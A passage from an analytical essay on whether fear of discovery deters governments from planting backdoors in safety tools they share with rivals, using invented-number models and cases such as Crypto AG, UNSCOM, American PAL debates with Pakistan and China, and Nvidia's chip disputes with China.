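Changes of government have a similar effect. Of the 150-unit loss, 100 units are the value of cooperation that would otherwise have continued indefinitely. A government that expects to leave office in four years, and cares only about what happens before then, would count at most four years of that cooperation, worth about 18 units at a discount rate of 5%. This reduces the loss it counts from 150 units to 68 and raises the discovery rate needed to deter it to about 15% a year. If the risk of exposure grows as files and former employees accumulate, even more of the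 loss falls on its successors.

Secrecy makes the split worse, because the people with the most to lose are often those from whom an intelligence service most wants to hide the operation. The Americans told neither Ekeus nor Butler. Gellman's sources said that the CIA told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the sources are right, the CIA told him to protect the operation, not to find out what UNSCOM stood to lose.

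American diplomats may not have known either. A week before the story appeared, a State Department spokesman called charges of espionage inside UNSCOM "unfathomable" except as material for Saddam's propaganda. Either he misled the press or his own government let him vouch for something untrue.

Some evidence suggests that those who lost out would have objected. During a disputed inspection in 1991, Ekeus found that American team leaders were reporting directly to Washington, and he stopped them. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that the IAEA would never have tolerated inspectors with a second employer if it had known of any. According to Ritter, the British withdrew their staff when the United States took over UNSCOM's own eavesdropping in 1998, because the Americans would not explain how they meant to use the data. An Australian specialist sent to Baghdad that July soon warned Ritter that the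 volume of material far exceeded what UNSCOM needed.

Besides wanting to avoid objections, a service has reason to tell few people about a backdoor because anyone who knows about it could reveal it. To estimate C honestly, the service has to consult the people who would bear it, which raises h.

### Can central review correct this?

A president or cabinet is responsible for diplomacy and arms control as well as intelligence, and can refuse an operation that would harm other parts of the government. A good review moves the decision up to this level, the first row of the table. The BND withdrew from Crypto AG partly out of concern for Germany's relations with its European partners, which suggests that such risks can sometimes influence the decision.

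Public evidence on how well review works is scarce, since the reviews are as secret as the operations. The officials who spoke to Gellman said they had weighed the harm to arms control and gone ahead anyway. The intelligence may have been worth that harm to a country that was bombing Iraq by the end of 1998, so their decision doesn't prove that the review failed. But reviews are only as good as the estimates behind them, and reviewers depend largely on the service that wants to run the operation for estimates of B and h. If the service tells them that discovery is very unlikely, they can take the full loss into account and still approve the operation.

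The Security Council tried a different remedy, giving the people who would bear the consequences of discovery more control over who worked for them. It required UNMOVIC's staff to be under UN contracts. Blix added a rule that intelligence should flow only to the inspectors, though he admitted that UNMOVIC probably told governments whether their tips had proved correct. He also ended UNSCOM's practice of briefing teams at an American base in Bahrain and set up a transit point in Cyprus.

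Both former UNSCOM leaders who commented on the reform had doubts about it. Ekeus said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that his borrowed staff had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff. Duelfer argued in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that borrowed staff were easier to discipline, because UNSCOM could send them home, while the UN found it very hard to dismiss its own employees. He also saw no way to avoid using people from the security services altogether, since ballistic missile experts seldom work anywhere else.

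Rules about staff also could not stop a government from spying on the inspectors from outside. MacAskill reports in *Blix I was a target too* that Blix suspected the United States of bugging his office and his New York home before the 2003 war, and discussed sensitive matters in restaurants or on the street.

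## Whether spying cases carry over to safety tools

The Americans who hid antennas in Iraq wanted to hear the Iraqi army's conversations, and UNSCOM's cameras kept working. Crypto AG and Dual EC were also used to collect intelligence. Their suppliers weakened the products, but a foreign ministry's poor cipher doesn't endanger Washington the way poor locks on a rival's warheads do.

This difference is the basis of the argument's fourth premise, that a supplier gains little from a backdoor in a safety tool because it wants the tool to work. The premise holds for only some backdoors. Adding accidents and war to the earlier model, again with invented numbers, helps show which ones.

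### Weakening a tool that protects the supplier

Suppose a weakening backdoor brings the supplier 10 units a year, perhaps because the rival's military AI fails more often and its projects fall behind. It also raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by an amount a, and such an accident costs the supplier A. Planting the backdoor then pays only if

B > hC + aA

If the extra risk is 0.1% a year and the loss from an accident is 10,000, the expected annual loss, aA, is 10. That cancels the whole benefit, so the supplier gains nothing even if nobody could discover the backdoor.

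This restraint works even if the recipient finds nothing, but it depends on the supplier's estimate of the risk. An extra 0.1% a year adds up to about a 3% chance of an accident over 30 years, and officials could easily overlook a risk that small. If they put the extra risk at 0.02% a year, they would expect to lose only 2 units a year to accidents. The discovery rate needed to deter them would then be (10 − 2)/150, or 5.3%, not far below the 6.7% in the original example.

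Deterrence also depends on where the harm would fall. An accidental missile launch could hit the supplier's own cities, but an explosion at one of the rival's munitions depots would not, and some officials might even welcome it. If the supplier lost only 500 units in an accident, an extra risk of 0.1% a year would mean an expected loss of half a unit a year, and deterrence would require a discovery rate of 6.3%.

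The comparison so far has been with a clean tool, but officials may be choosing between a weakened tool and no tool. Leaving discovery aside, suppose an accident causes a loss of 10,000 units, and its yearly chance is 0.5% without the tool, 0.3% with a weakened version and 0.2% with a clean one. The supplier then expects to lose 50 units a year if it offers nothing. If it offers the weakened tool, it loses 30 to accidents and gains 10 from the backdoor, for a net loss of 20, the same as with the clean tool. If the intelligence service will approve the transfer only with a backdoor, officials who care about safety have good reason to accept, so a supplier that sincerely wants to make its rival's weapons safer might still hand over a weakened tool.

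### Spying through a tool that works

A collection backdoor does not raise the accident risk, so aA is zero and the condition is again B > hC. The supplier wants the tool to work, and this even helps it spy, because the recipient will install a reliable tool in more places and keep it longer.

The supplier's own concern for safety deters it only because the recipient may remove the tool after discovering the backdoor. If removal permanently raises the accident risk by 0.1% a year, the supplier loses another 10 units a year, or 200 in present value at a 5% discount rate. Its total loss from discovery rises from 150 to 350, and the discovery rate needed to deter it falls from 6.7% to 2.9%. If the recipient has its own replacement running after five years, the extra loss is only about 44 and the required rate is 5.2%. If the recipient patches the tool and keeps using it, the required rate stays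 at 6.7%.

A supplier with a real interest in its rival's safety can therefore lose much more from discovery. But even 2.9% is above the 2% a year that the Crypto AG case suggests, and the extra loss does not deter a supplier that considers discovery impossible.

### A switch for wartime

A supplier may leave a disabling backdoor unused for decades, then use it once, in a war. If the chance of war is 1% a year and disabling the rival's systems would then be worth 2,000 units, the backdoor is worth an average of 20 units a year, twice as much as the collection backdoor. If discovery would cause the supplier a loss of 150 units, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 13.3% a year to deter it. If that chance is 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%, and war would end the arrangement, the disabling backdoor has a present value of (20 − 3)/(0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01), or about 213 units, compared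 with 100 for the collection backdoor.

Using the switch reveals it, but the supplier's reputation may matter little by then, because war has already ended the cooperation and one more hostile act will hardly surprise an enemy. Even if the supplier still lost the full 150, the switch would be worth 1,850 in a war instead of 2,000, or 18.5 a year.

Deterrence weakens as war approaches. If the chance of war in the coming year rises to 20%, the switch is worth 400 a year, and the recipient would have to be able to find it within about four and a half months on average to deter the supplier. The supplier could also wait until war is that likely and then add the switch in a software update.

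The benefit may be smaller than this estimate. A lock that the rival has modified might ignore the hidden command, and the chance of war between two nuclear powers may be far below 1% a year. At 0.1%, the switch would be worth only 2 units a year. The loss from discovery could also be much larger than 150 units, because a government that finds a hidden switch in its weapons may conclude that the supplier was preparing to attack. If the loss were 1,000 units, a 2% discovery rate would be enough to deter the supplier, even with a 1% chance of war.

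Even the suspicion of a disabling switch is dangerous, because in a crisis a rival may disconnect its locks, or fire early for fear of losing the ability to fire at all. A supplier that foresees this has to include the risk in aA, so its interest in safety also gives some protection against disabling backdoors.

In September 2024, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, attacked Hezbollah operatives in Lebanon and Syria with thousands of exploding pagers and hundreds of exploding radios that it had compromised in the supply chain, according to Grey Dynamics' *Covert Action Today*. The attack shows that such an operation is possible, but it is weak evidence about rivals that cooperate, because Israel was already fighting Hezbollah and so had no cooperation to lose.

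The table compares the three kinds of backdoor, with the cost of discovery at 150 throughout and leaving out the effects of suspicion.

| Backdoor | Yearly benefit | Yearly accident cost to the supplier | Discovery rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 10 | 10 | None |
| Collection | 10 | 0 | 6.7% a year |
| Disabling | 20 | 0 | 13.3% a year |

Self-interest can stop a supplier from weakening a tool even if discovery is impossible, but only fear of discovery can deter the supplier from spying through it. Deterring a backdoor meant to be switched on in wartime may take more fear of discovery than any recipient can create.

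The spying cases are therefore a fair guide to backdoors that collect intelligence through safety tools, but a poor guide to other kinds of backdoor. Crypto AG's owners weakened ciphers for decades, which does not mean they would have weakened a lock on a Soviet warhead.

### The cases missing from the record

Even for collection backdoors, the known cases cannot show how well deterrence works. Historians know about Crypto AG and the antennas in Iraq because someone exposed them. They do not know about backdoors that are still hidden, which makes governments look more restrained than they are. They also rarely learn of a government that considered a backdoor and decided against it, which has the opposite effect.

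Suppose that governments have had 100 opportunities to plant a backdoor in equipment they supplied, and that the public knows of three backdoors. Two very different histories, both invented, fit those three cases:

| What happened | Strong deterrence | Weak deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and discovered | 3 | 3 |
| Planted and still hidden | 1 | 57 |
| Not planted, for fear of discovery | 60 | 4 |
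| Not planted, for other reasons | 36 | 36 |

In both histories, governments would have planted 64 backdoors without fear of discovery. That fear prevented 94% of them under strong deterrence and 6% under weak deterrence. Each history is also internally consistent. Three of the four backdoors planted under strong deterrence came to light, so suppliers had good reason to be afraid, whereas only three of the 60 planted under weak deterrence did.

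A fourth exposed case would hardly help distinguish strong deterrence from weak, since it could occur under either. Taking apart 20 of the 100 tools, chosen at random, would be much more informative. If the examiners never missed a backdoor, they would expect to find about one under strong deterrence and about 12 under weak deterrence.

Studying only exposed cases also inflates estimates of how quickly backdoors are discovered. Suppose suppliers planted many backdoors 50 years ago and the true discovery rate is 2% a year. About 63% would have been discovered by now, after 21 years on average. A researcher who studied only those would estimate a rate of nearly 5%, because the backdoors that take longest to discover would still be hidden. The rough estimates for Crypto AG (2% a year) and the antennas in Iraq (33%) both come from exposed operations, so they may be too high.

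### Does the risk of exposure restrain covert action?

Political scientists have better data on a related subject, covert action, or secret attempts to influence events in another country, such as by supporting a coup. The US government has declassified many of its Cold War files, including records of what officials discussed beforehand.

Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, tested whether leaders avoid covert action where exposure is more likely. They measured that risk by the density of communication networks in the target country, since good communications make it harder to keep a foreign plot secret. Their data covered declassified American military and electoral interventions meant to subvert governments during the Cold War. Leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives where networks were dense. The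 pattern held for five measures of the networks and passed placebo tests, which check that a method does not find an effect where there should be none.

The finding concerns the choice between covert action and other options, so a president who gave up a secret plot and sent troops openly would fit the pattern. A supplier that left a tool clean and relied on satellites would make a similar choice. Using declassified cases is less of a problem than it might seem. If exposure makes an operation more likely to be declassified, the data would contain too many covert operations in well-connected countries, which would hide the pattern rather than create it.

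Later work by Poznansky suggests that officials do think about exposure in this way. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) cites Poznansky's 2022 finding that decision-makers are well aware of the risk from communication technology and authorise covert action more cautiously because of it. But the risk does not always stop a state from acting. Russia sent troops into eastern Ukraine when smartphones were already common, and de Buchet recalls that photographs from personal smartphones proved in 2014 that the troops were there.

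Nedal and Schramm (2025) give an idea of the size of the effect. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* examines how attention from the US Congress affected covert attempts to change foreign governments. Floor speeches are public, so when legislators take an interest in the CIA, an operation becomes harder to keep secret and more damaging to the president if it comes out.

To measure attention, Nedal and Schramm collected about 1.8 million floor speeches from 1945 to 1991 and picked out those that mentioned intelligence. A computer program sorted these by their wording into ten topics, one of which turned out to be the oversight of intelligence agencies. They used that topic's yearly share of all speeches as their measure and compared it with the known covert regime-change operations that the United States began between 1947 and 1989.

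With other factors held at typical values, a new operation against a given country was less than a third as likely in a year of high attention (90th percentile) as in a year of low attention (10th percentile). The comparison allowed for differences between presidents, election years and Soviet operations in the target country, among other things. A separate analysis of the number of new operations each year also found fewer when attention was high.

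Nedal and Schramm do not draw strong causal conclusions from these statistics. Operations could attract attention, but then the two would tend to rise together, and in the data one falls as the other rises. Relations with the Soviet Union are a more serious complication, because when tension eased around 1970, presidents may have had less reason to intervene, while Congress became less willing to defer to them. Researchers also disagree about which kind of domestic pressure matters. According to Nedal and Schramm, Smith's *Secret but Constrained* (2019) attributed the pattern before the reforms of the 1970s mainly to opposition parties in Congress. Nedal and Schramm found no significant effect of divided government.

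A similar effect on backdoors would still leave recipients at substantial risk. Suppose a supplier with no fear of discovery would put backdoors in 60% of the tools it gave away. Cutting that by two-thirds would leave backdoors in 20%. The restraint also did not last. Congressional attention fell after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and covert operations surged under President Reagan. A safety tool could remain in use through several such shifts in political attention.

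Other researchers put more weight on how often governments go ahead with covert operations. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019) reports findings by political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, whose data include 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. She found that more than 60% of covert interventions failed and that most operations did not stay covert. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that plausible deniability, a government's ability to deny an operation convincingly, "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". This is compatible with Nedal and Schramm's result, because fear of exposure can reduce the number of operations while leaving many that a government considers worth the risk.

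Backdoors differ from coups in ways that could weaken or strengthen the deterrent effect of discovery. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* notes that covert action had to stay small to remain deniable, and that cyberspace allows similar activities on a much larger scale. A software backdoor can reach every copy of a tool, and if it only collects intelligence, there is no coup to investigate. But the recipient of a backdoored tool has the evidence.

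Governments can also influence what others suspect. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2025) use formal models to study circumstantial evidence, such as an outcome that suits a powerful state and that the state had the means to cause. They find that such a state can make its denials more believable by openly promoting public coercion, and even by inviting some scrutiny. A supplier could similarly speak openly about its interest in the rival's safety and open one part of a tool to inspection while hiding the backdoor in another.

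### Decisions to hold back

In some discussions in the declassified files, fear of exposure changed a decision. In June 1973 American officials were considering whether to keep covertly supporting opponents of Chile's president, Salvador Allende. A Senate subcommittee was already investigating earlier American activities there. As Nedal and Schramm recount, one diplomat said the risk of exposure was greater in Washington than in Chile. John Kubisch, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, did not think the benefits outweighed the risks.

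After a failed coup that summer seemed to endanger the opposition's survival, Kubisch became more supportive, though he warned that exposure would now do far more damage than before. A month before the coup that overthrew Allende, the White House committee that approved covert operations let the funding continue but declined to support new partners or make more explicit commitments to the coup plotters. The expected benefit had risen, so fear of exposure limited the operation without stopping it.

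Something similar happened over Angola in 1975, when President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep a Soviet-backed movement from power. A 1974 law required the administration to report covert operations to six congressional committees. In February Kissinger said that he and Ford would authorise no covert operations until they had sorted out the problem. That summer William Colby, the CIA's director, told Ford he was worried about "leakage and scandal" and proposed sending money rather than weapons. The United States still intervened, but relied more on allies such as France, Israel and South Africa.

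A supplier that fears discovery might also adapt instead of giving up. It could choose a smaller backdoor, have an ally plant it or disguise it as a mistake. The BND took the last approach when it required that Crypto AG's flaws pass for human error.

None of these decisions was a choice to leave shared equipment free of backdoors. There seems to be no published record of a government considering a backdoor in a tool it was sharing and leaving it out for fear of discovery. American and Russian laboratories worked together on warhead safety for about a decade from the mid-1990s without any publicly known backdoor, but that does not show whether anyone proposed one. The BND's withdrawal from Crypto AG is closer to an example of deterrence, but it came after 23 years of spying.

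Records of a government deciding against a backdoor would be rare even if restraint were common. Officials who expect a refusal may never put the proposal in writing, and a government may withhold a memo rejecting a backdoor because it could show a rival how to build one. A government might release such a memo to reassure its rival, but the rival would not know which other memos it had withheld.

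## Why a recipient may refuse a clean tool

Fear of discovery can keep a supplier from backdooring a tool without persuading the recipient to install it, because the recipient can't observe the supplier's decision. The recipient has to judge from the tool, the supplier's assurances and a public record that includes Crypto AG, Dual EC and the antennas in Iraq, without seeing what the supplier would gain from spying or how likely the supplier thinks discovery is.

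Suppose the recipient searches hard enough to have a 10% chance each year of finding a backdoor, and discovery would do the supplier 150 units of harm. The supplier then gains from a backdoor only if it is worth more than 15 units a year. This one would be worth 10, so the supplier leaves the tool clean. But the recipient does not know the backdoor's value and thinks any figure between 5 and 20 equally likely. A third of that range lies above 15, so the recipient puts the chance of a backdoor at one in three. The supplier could say that the true value is 10, but a supplier with 20 to gain would make the same claim.

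### How much suspicion a recipient can afford

Let G be the benefit of a clean tool compared with the recipient's best alternative, which may be a tool of its own or none at all. Let L be the net loss from a backdoored tool, after counting whatever safety it still provides. If q is the recipient's belief that the tool has a backdoor, installing it brings an expected gain of (1 − q)G − qL. This is positive only if

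q < G/(G + L)

If L equals G, the recipient can accept the tool as long as its suspicion is below 50%. If L is 9 times G, that limit falls to 10%, and if L is 99 times G, it falls to 1%.

Deterrence would have to be extremely effective to meet that standard. In the previous section's invented history of strong deterrence, fear of discovery prevented 60 of 64 backdoors, but suppliers still backdoored 4 of every 100 tools. A recipient that knew this but could not tell the tools apart would have a 4% suspicion of each. If its limit were 1%, it would refuse all 100, including the 96 clean ones. It would accept them only if fear of discovery prevented more than 63 of the 64 backdoors.

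The limit depends on how much harm a backdoor could do. If a backdoored tool otherwise works as well as a clean one, and H is the total harm the recipient expects from the backdoor, then L is H − G, and the limit becomes G/H. The table gives invented values for three tools that might protect the same warheads.

| Tool | Benefit (G) | Expected harm from a backdoor (H) | Suspicion at which the recipient refuses |
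|---|---|---|---|
| Lock inside each warhead | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Sensor at the storage site | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Fence around the site | 10 | 2 | Never |

The lock's harm of 1,000 could be a 5% chance of war during its lifetime multiplied by a loss of 20,000 if the warheads then failed. A hidden switch could disable every warhead that has the same lock, and the supplier would use it when the recipient most needed the warheads. Even an unused switch does harm, because a supplier that believes it can disable the recipient's arsenal has less reason to fear the recipient.

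A backdoored sensor might reveal when the guards change shifts, but the weapons would still work without the sensor. A fence gives the supplier almost nothing to exploit beyond the site's layout. The recipient would accept the fence even if it knew the supplier had learned something from building it.

Officials may be more cautious than the rule implies. An official who approves a backdoored lock can expect the blame if it fails in a war, but one who turns down a clean lock will probably escape blame for a later accident, since few people will connect the two. Officials who weigh blame this way count all of L but only part of G, so they refuse at an even lower level of suspicion.

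### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to study when states manage to share nuclear safety technology. He found that Pakistani officials feared American PALs would contain a kill switch. Yet Pakistan accepted about $100 million in simpler security aid from the United States.

The rule predicts this pattern. Pakistan had much the same reasons to distrust the United States in both cases, but a backdoor inside a warhead could do far more damage than one in equipment outside it.

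But the simpler aid was also easier for Washington to give. According to New York Times reporting by David Sanger and William Broad, quoted by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis in *No PALs For Paks* (2007), American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. Many government nuclear experts wanted to share PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. The State Department and others held that a transfer would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American law, and some officials feared it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Bush administration decided that it could not legally share the system.

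On this account, Pakistan never had the chance to refuse an American lock. Its fear of a kill switch may have made the plan less attractive to both sides, but the legal objection would have stopped the transfer even if Pakistan had trusted the United States completely.

Easing one government's fear would also have worsened the other's. A sealed lock would have revealed little about American designs, but Pakistani engineers could not have inspected it. If the Americans had explained every circuit, Pakistan could have trusted the lock more but would also have learned more about those designs. Lewis recalls a friend's 1999 argument that Pakistan's coup that year showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. With that information, Pakistan could have built its own locks, as the Soviet Union could after the talks of the 1960s. That would have removed the danger of an American backdoor,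 but the Americans would still have worried about giving away too much.

### American visitors at Chinese weapons sites

According to Ding, Chinese officials were also reluctant to take American devices but continued laboratory exchanges that they knew included intelligence officers.

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's account of these exchanges. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and later spent years trying to revive the contacts, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. In June 1990, five Americans visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and several of its weapons institutes. Two were Los Alamos weapons scientists. The other three also knew about nuclear weapons, but they had ties to American foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew this. Hecker calls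 the access the group received extraordinary.

The hosts invited the visitors even though they could be almost certain that the visitors would report what they saw. In the terms of the rule, q was close to 100%, so the visit made sense only if H was smaller than G. That is plausible, because China chose what to show. When Hecker led a delegation to the main weapons laboratory in Mianyang in October 1994, his hosts' organisation carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week, which he did not know at the time.

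The benefit was large. Hecker thinks the Chinese were more interested in learning how American laboratories trained scientists and organised research than in obtaining particular weapons secrets. They could learn that from conversation and return visits, without installing anything.

One episode suggests that China was not always reluctant. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur as a private citizen. Chinese specialists asked him for help with PAL technology, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

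The specialists' request and the reluctance Ding found can both be genuine. The specialists asked for help with a technology, and may not have been willing to put a finished American lock in a Chinese warhead. They may also have been less suspicious than the officials above them. Either way, fear of backdoors did not stop China from seeking help with the kind of tool in which a backdoor would be most dangerous.

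China had good reason to ask, since Hecker and his colleagues had concluded by 1994 that it kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard meant to prevent a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. That year, his Chinese hosts expressed particular interest in working together on weapons safety and security.

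The United States again limited what it would share with China. Sanger and Broad report that the Clinton administration withheld PALs in the early 1990s for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. The State Department later restricted the laboratory programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had by then received help with PALs from Russia. If so, American PALs would have been less valuable, because G measures only what a tool adds beyond the alternatives.

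### How the laboratory programme ended

The programme's largest project was a week-long demonstration at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998. American and Chinese specialists showed officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials.

The next year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying, but advised against abandoning scientific contacts. American officials and legislators still strongly discouraged such contacts, and China cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

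When the Bush administration tried to revive the programme in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's weapons research, required an American letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that Qian would not give way because much of the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report and regarded the scientists who built China's weapons with near contempt. The scientists were hurt that even family and friends seemed to believe the accusations.

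So China refused to resume this cooperation for a reason unrelated to backdoors. A supplier that assumes every refusal comes from fear of backdoors may offer more technical proof when the recipient wants an apology.

Civilian work did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve physical protection at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. A jointly planned nuclear security training centre opened near Beijing in 2016. These projects involved the kind of equipment that the rule predicts a wary recipient will accept. But Qian's conditions excluded the weapons laboratory and allowed civilian institutes to take part, which would have produced the same division even if nobody feared a backdoor.

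Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down again. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition was the cause. Experts from the two countries still met at the training centre in July 2026.

### Suspicion or too little contact?

Ding's own explanation for the failed transfers is too little contact between the two sides' technical experts. Fitting a modern lock into a warhead takes practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so engineers need to work together for some time before one side can use what the other knows.

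Hecker planned the Chinese programme on similar lines. He wanted to begin with basic science and build enough trust to move on to weapons safety. RAND similarly argues from the PAL precedent that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

Russia is the best evidence for this view. Its laboratories had as much reason as China's to fear an American backdoor, yet they worked with American laboratories on warhead safety in the 1990s. Their contacts with the Americans were broader and less tightly controlled than China's, and Hecker says the two sides worked as peers. But Russia was also in political and economic turmoil, so it had more to gain from help, and two experienced nuclear powers had fewer design secrets to lose to each other.

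Contact and suspicion partly overlap as explanations. An engineer who has helped to build a lock knows what is in it, which lowers q. Contact also helps the recipient use the lock properly, which raises G. Ding's view and the decision rule differ over a sealed device. More seminars might teach Pakistani engineers how to install an American lock, but would do little to lower a suspicion that had to stay below 1%.

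Pakistan and China were both suspicious, and Pakistan's suspicion looks strong, but neither case shows that suspicion alone prevented a transfer, because American law and secrecy stood in the way each time. A clear test would need an American government that was legally able and willing to hand over a lock, and a recipient that refused it despite plenty of technical contact.

### China and Nvidia's chips

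A more recent dispute did involve a product the supplier was willing to sell. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most advanced AI models, designed the H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

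The regulator offered no test results of its own. It cited unnamed American AI experts and, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025), calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill to that effect in May, the Chip Security Act, which would have required "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling.

The accusation differs between translations. In Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the experts revealed that Nvidia's chips "have mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies". In Tang's version, Nvidia had developed the technology to do these things. The first wording suggests that the chips already had these features, while the second could mean only that Nvidia knew how to add them.

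Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposed American proposals to require kill switches. According to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, Reber argued that backdoors would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

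Nvidia, the supplier, was vouching for its own product by pointing to what it would lose if a backdoor were discovered. It does have a great deal to lose, but Beijing had little reason to be reassured. A company that had planted a backdoor would publish the same denial, and an honest security chief might not know what an intelligence agency had done. Thubron thought the post was unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities.

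The dispute then extended to the more powerful H200, which Washington agreed to license for China. In January 2026 Beijing told companies to buy it only in special circumstances, such as university research. An unnamed source told Reuters that the wording was so severe that it amounted to a ban for now. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), Chinese firms had ordered about 2 million H200s, worth more than $54 billion.

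The restrictions allowed some trade. By 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), a Vietnamese report on figures from a congressional committee, lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

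Actual sales were much lower. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, or roughly 90,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 each implied by the January orders. In November it announced that it had stopped supplying them, but gave no reason. A Chinese lawyer quoted in tv3.lt's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai* (2026) expected the halt to have little practical effect, because Beijing had been steering its technology companies away from the H200 since January.

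### Tracking in the open

In November 2026 Nvidia began to require location checks, one of the features that the Chinese regulator had warned about, for chips outside China. Its Fleet Intelligence software helps data centre operators monitor their chips and check where they are. American officials wanted to stop smugglers from moving restricted chips to China.

The check uses network delay, not satellite positioning, to limit where a chip can be. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), every Nvidia data centre chip carries a digital certificate from the factory. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to an Nvidia server. The signature shows which chip produced the readings, and the delay shows the farthest it can be from the server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200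 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within four milliseconds of the request must come from a machine no more than about 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem closer.

In early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia needed the software only if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. But on 30 November, Nvidia made it compulsory for specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States. Nvidia also said the tool would make Commerce Department audits easier, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026).

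Fleet Intelligence is not a backdoor, because Nvidia tells its customers about it and they install the software themselves. These reports describe no way for Nvidia to shut down a chip through it. They make the regulator's concern about tracking more plausible, though they do not prove it right about the H20. They also show how soon a voluntary feature can become compulsory when the supplier's government applies pressure.

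Some Chinese companies will probably encounter the system abroad. Chinese companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A Chinese company that rents a machine with the system will know that an American company can verify the machine's location, so the Chinese company can decide what to run on it with that in mind.

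### Sincere and tactical suspicion

A government that accuses a supplier of planting a backdoor may really fear one, but it may also want to protect its own industry or gain an advantage in negotiations. Observers of the H200 restrictions suggested all three motives, according to BGR. Better evidence that a tool is clean can reduce a real fear, but it will not satisfy a government that mainly wants to sell its own chips.

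The timing of the summons is weak evidence that the regulator was bargaining. Chen (2025) points out in *For Nvidia* that it came only days after US-China trade talks in Stockholm, which fits that explanation. But the H20 had just become available again and the tracking bill was less than three months old, so a regulator with sincere concerns would have had good reason to raise them then too.

A government may start refusing American chips when a domestic substitute appears, even if its fear of backdoors is sincere and has not changed. In the decision rule, a better Chinese chip reduces G, the benefit an American chip adds. If the expected harm from a backdoor is 100 units and G falls from 10 to 2, the highest acceptable suspicion falls from 10% to 2%. A government with a constant suspicion of 5% would buy the American chip at first and refuse it later, just as a protectionist government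 would.

Behaviour that would be likely under one motive and unlikely under the other is more useful evidence. The probabilities below are invented and start from an even chance that the suspicion is sincere.

| What the government does | Probability if sincere | Probability if tactical | Revised chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a tool that its own industry can replace | 90% | 90% | 50% |
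| Refuses a tool for which it has no good substitute | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Lets its military use the tool while warning others against it | 20% | 60% | 25% |

China's restrictions in January 2026 partly resemble the middle row. BGR quotes an analyst's estimate that about 60% of China's leading AI models depend on Nvidia hardware, and domestic manufacturers could not quickly replace 2 million H200s. Beijing was willing to slow its own AI companies, so the restrictions are less likely to have been an empty bargaining threat. They could still be industrial policy, because governments often accept short-term losses to build up a domestic industry. Beijing had earlier considered requiring companies to buy a share of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, which would do little for security if the rest came from Nvidia.

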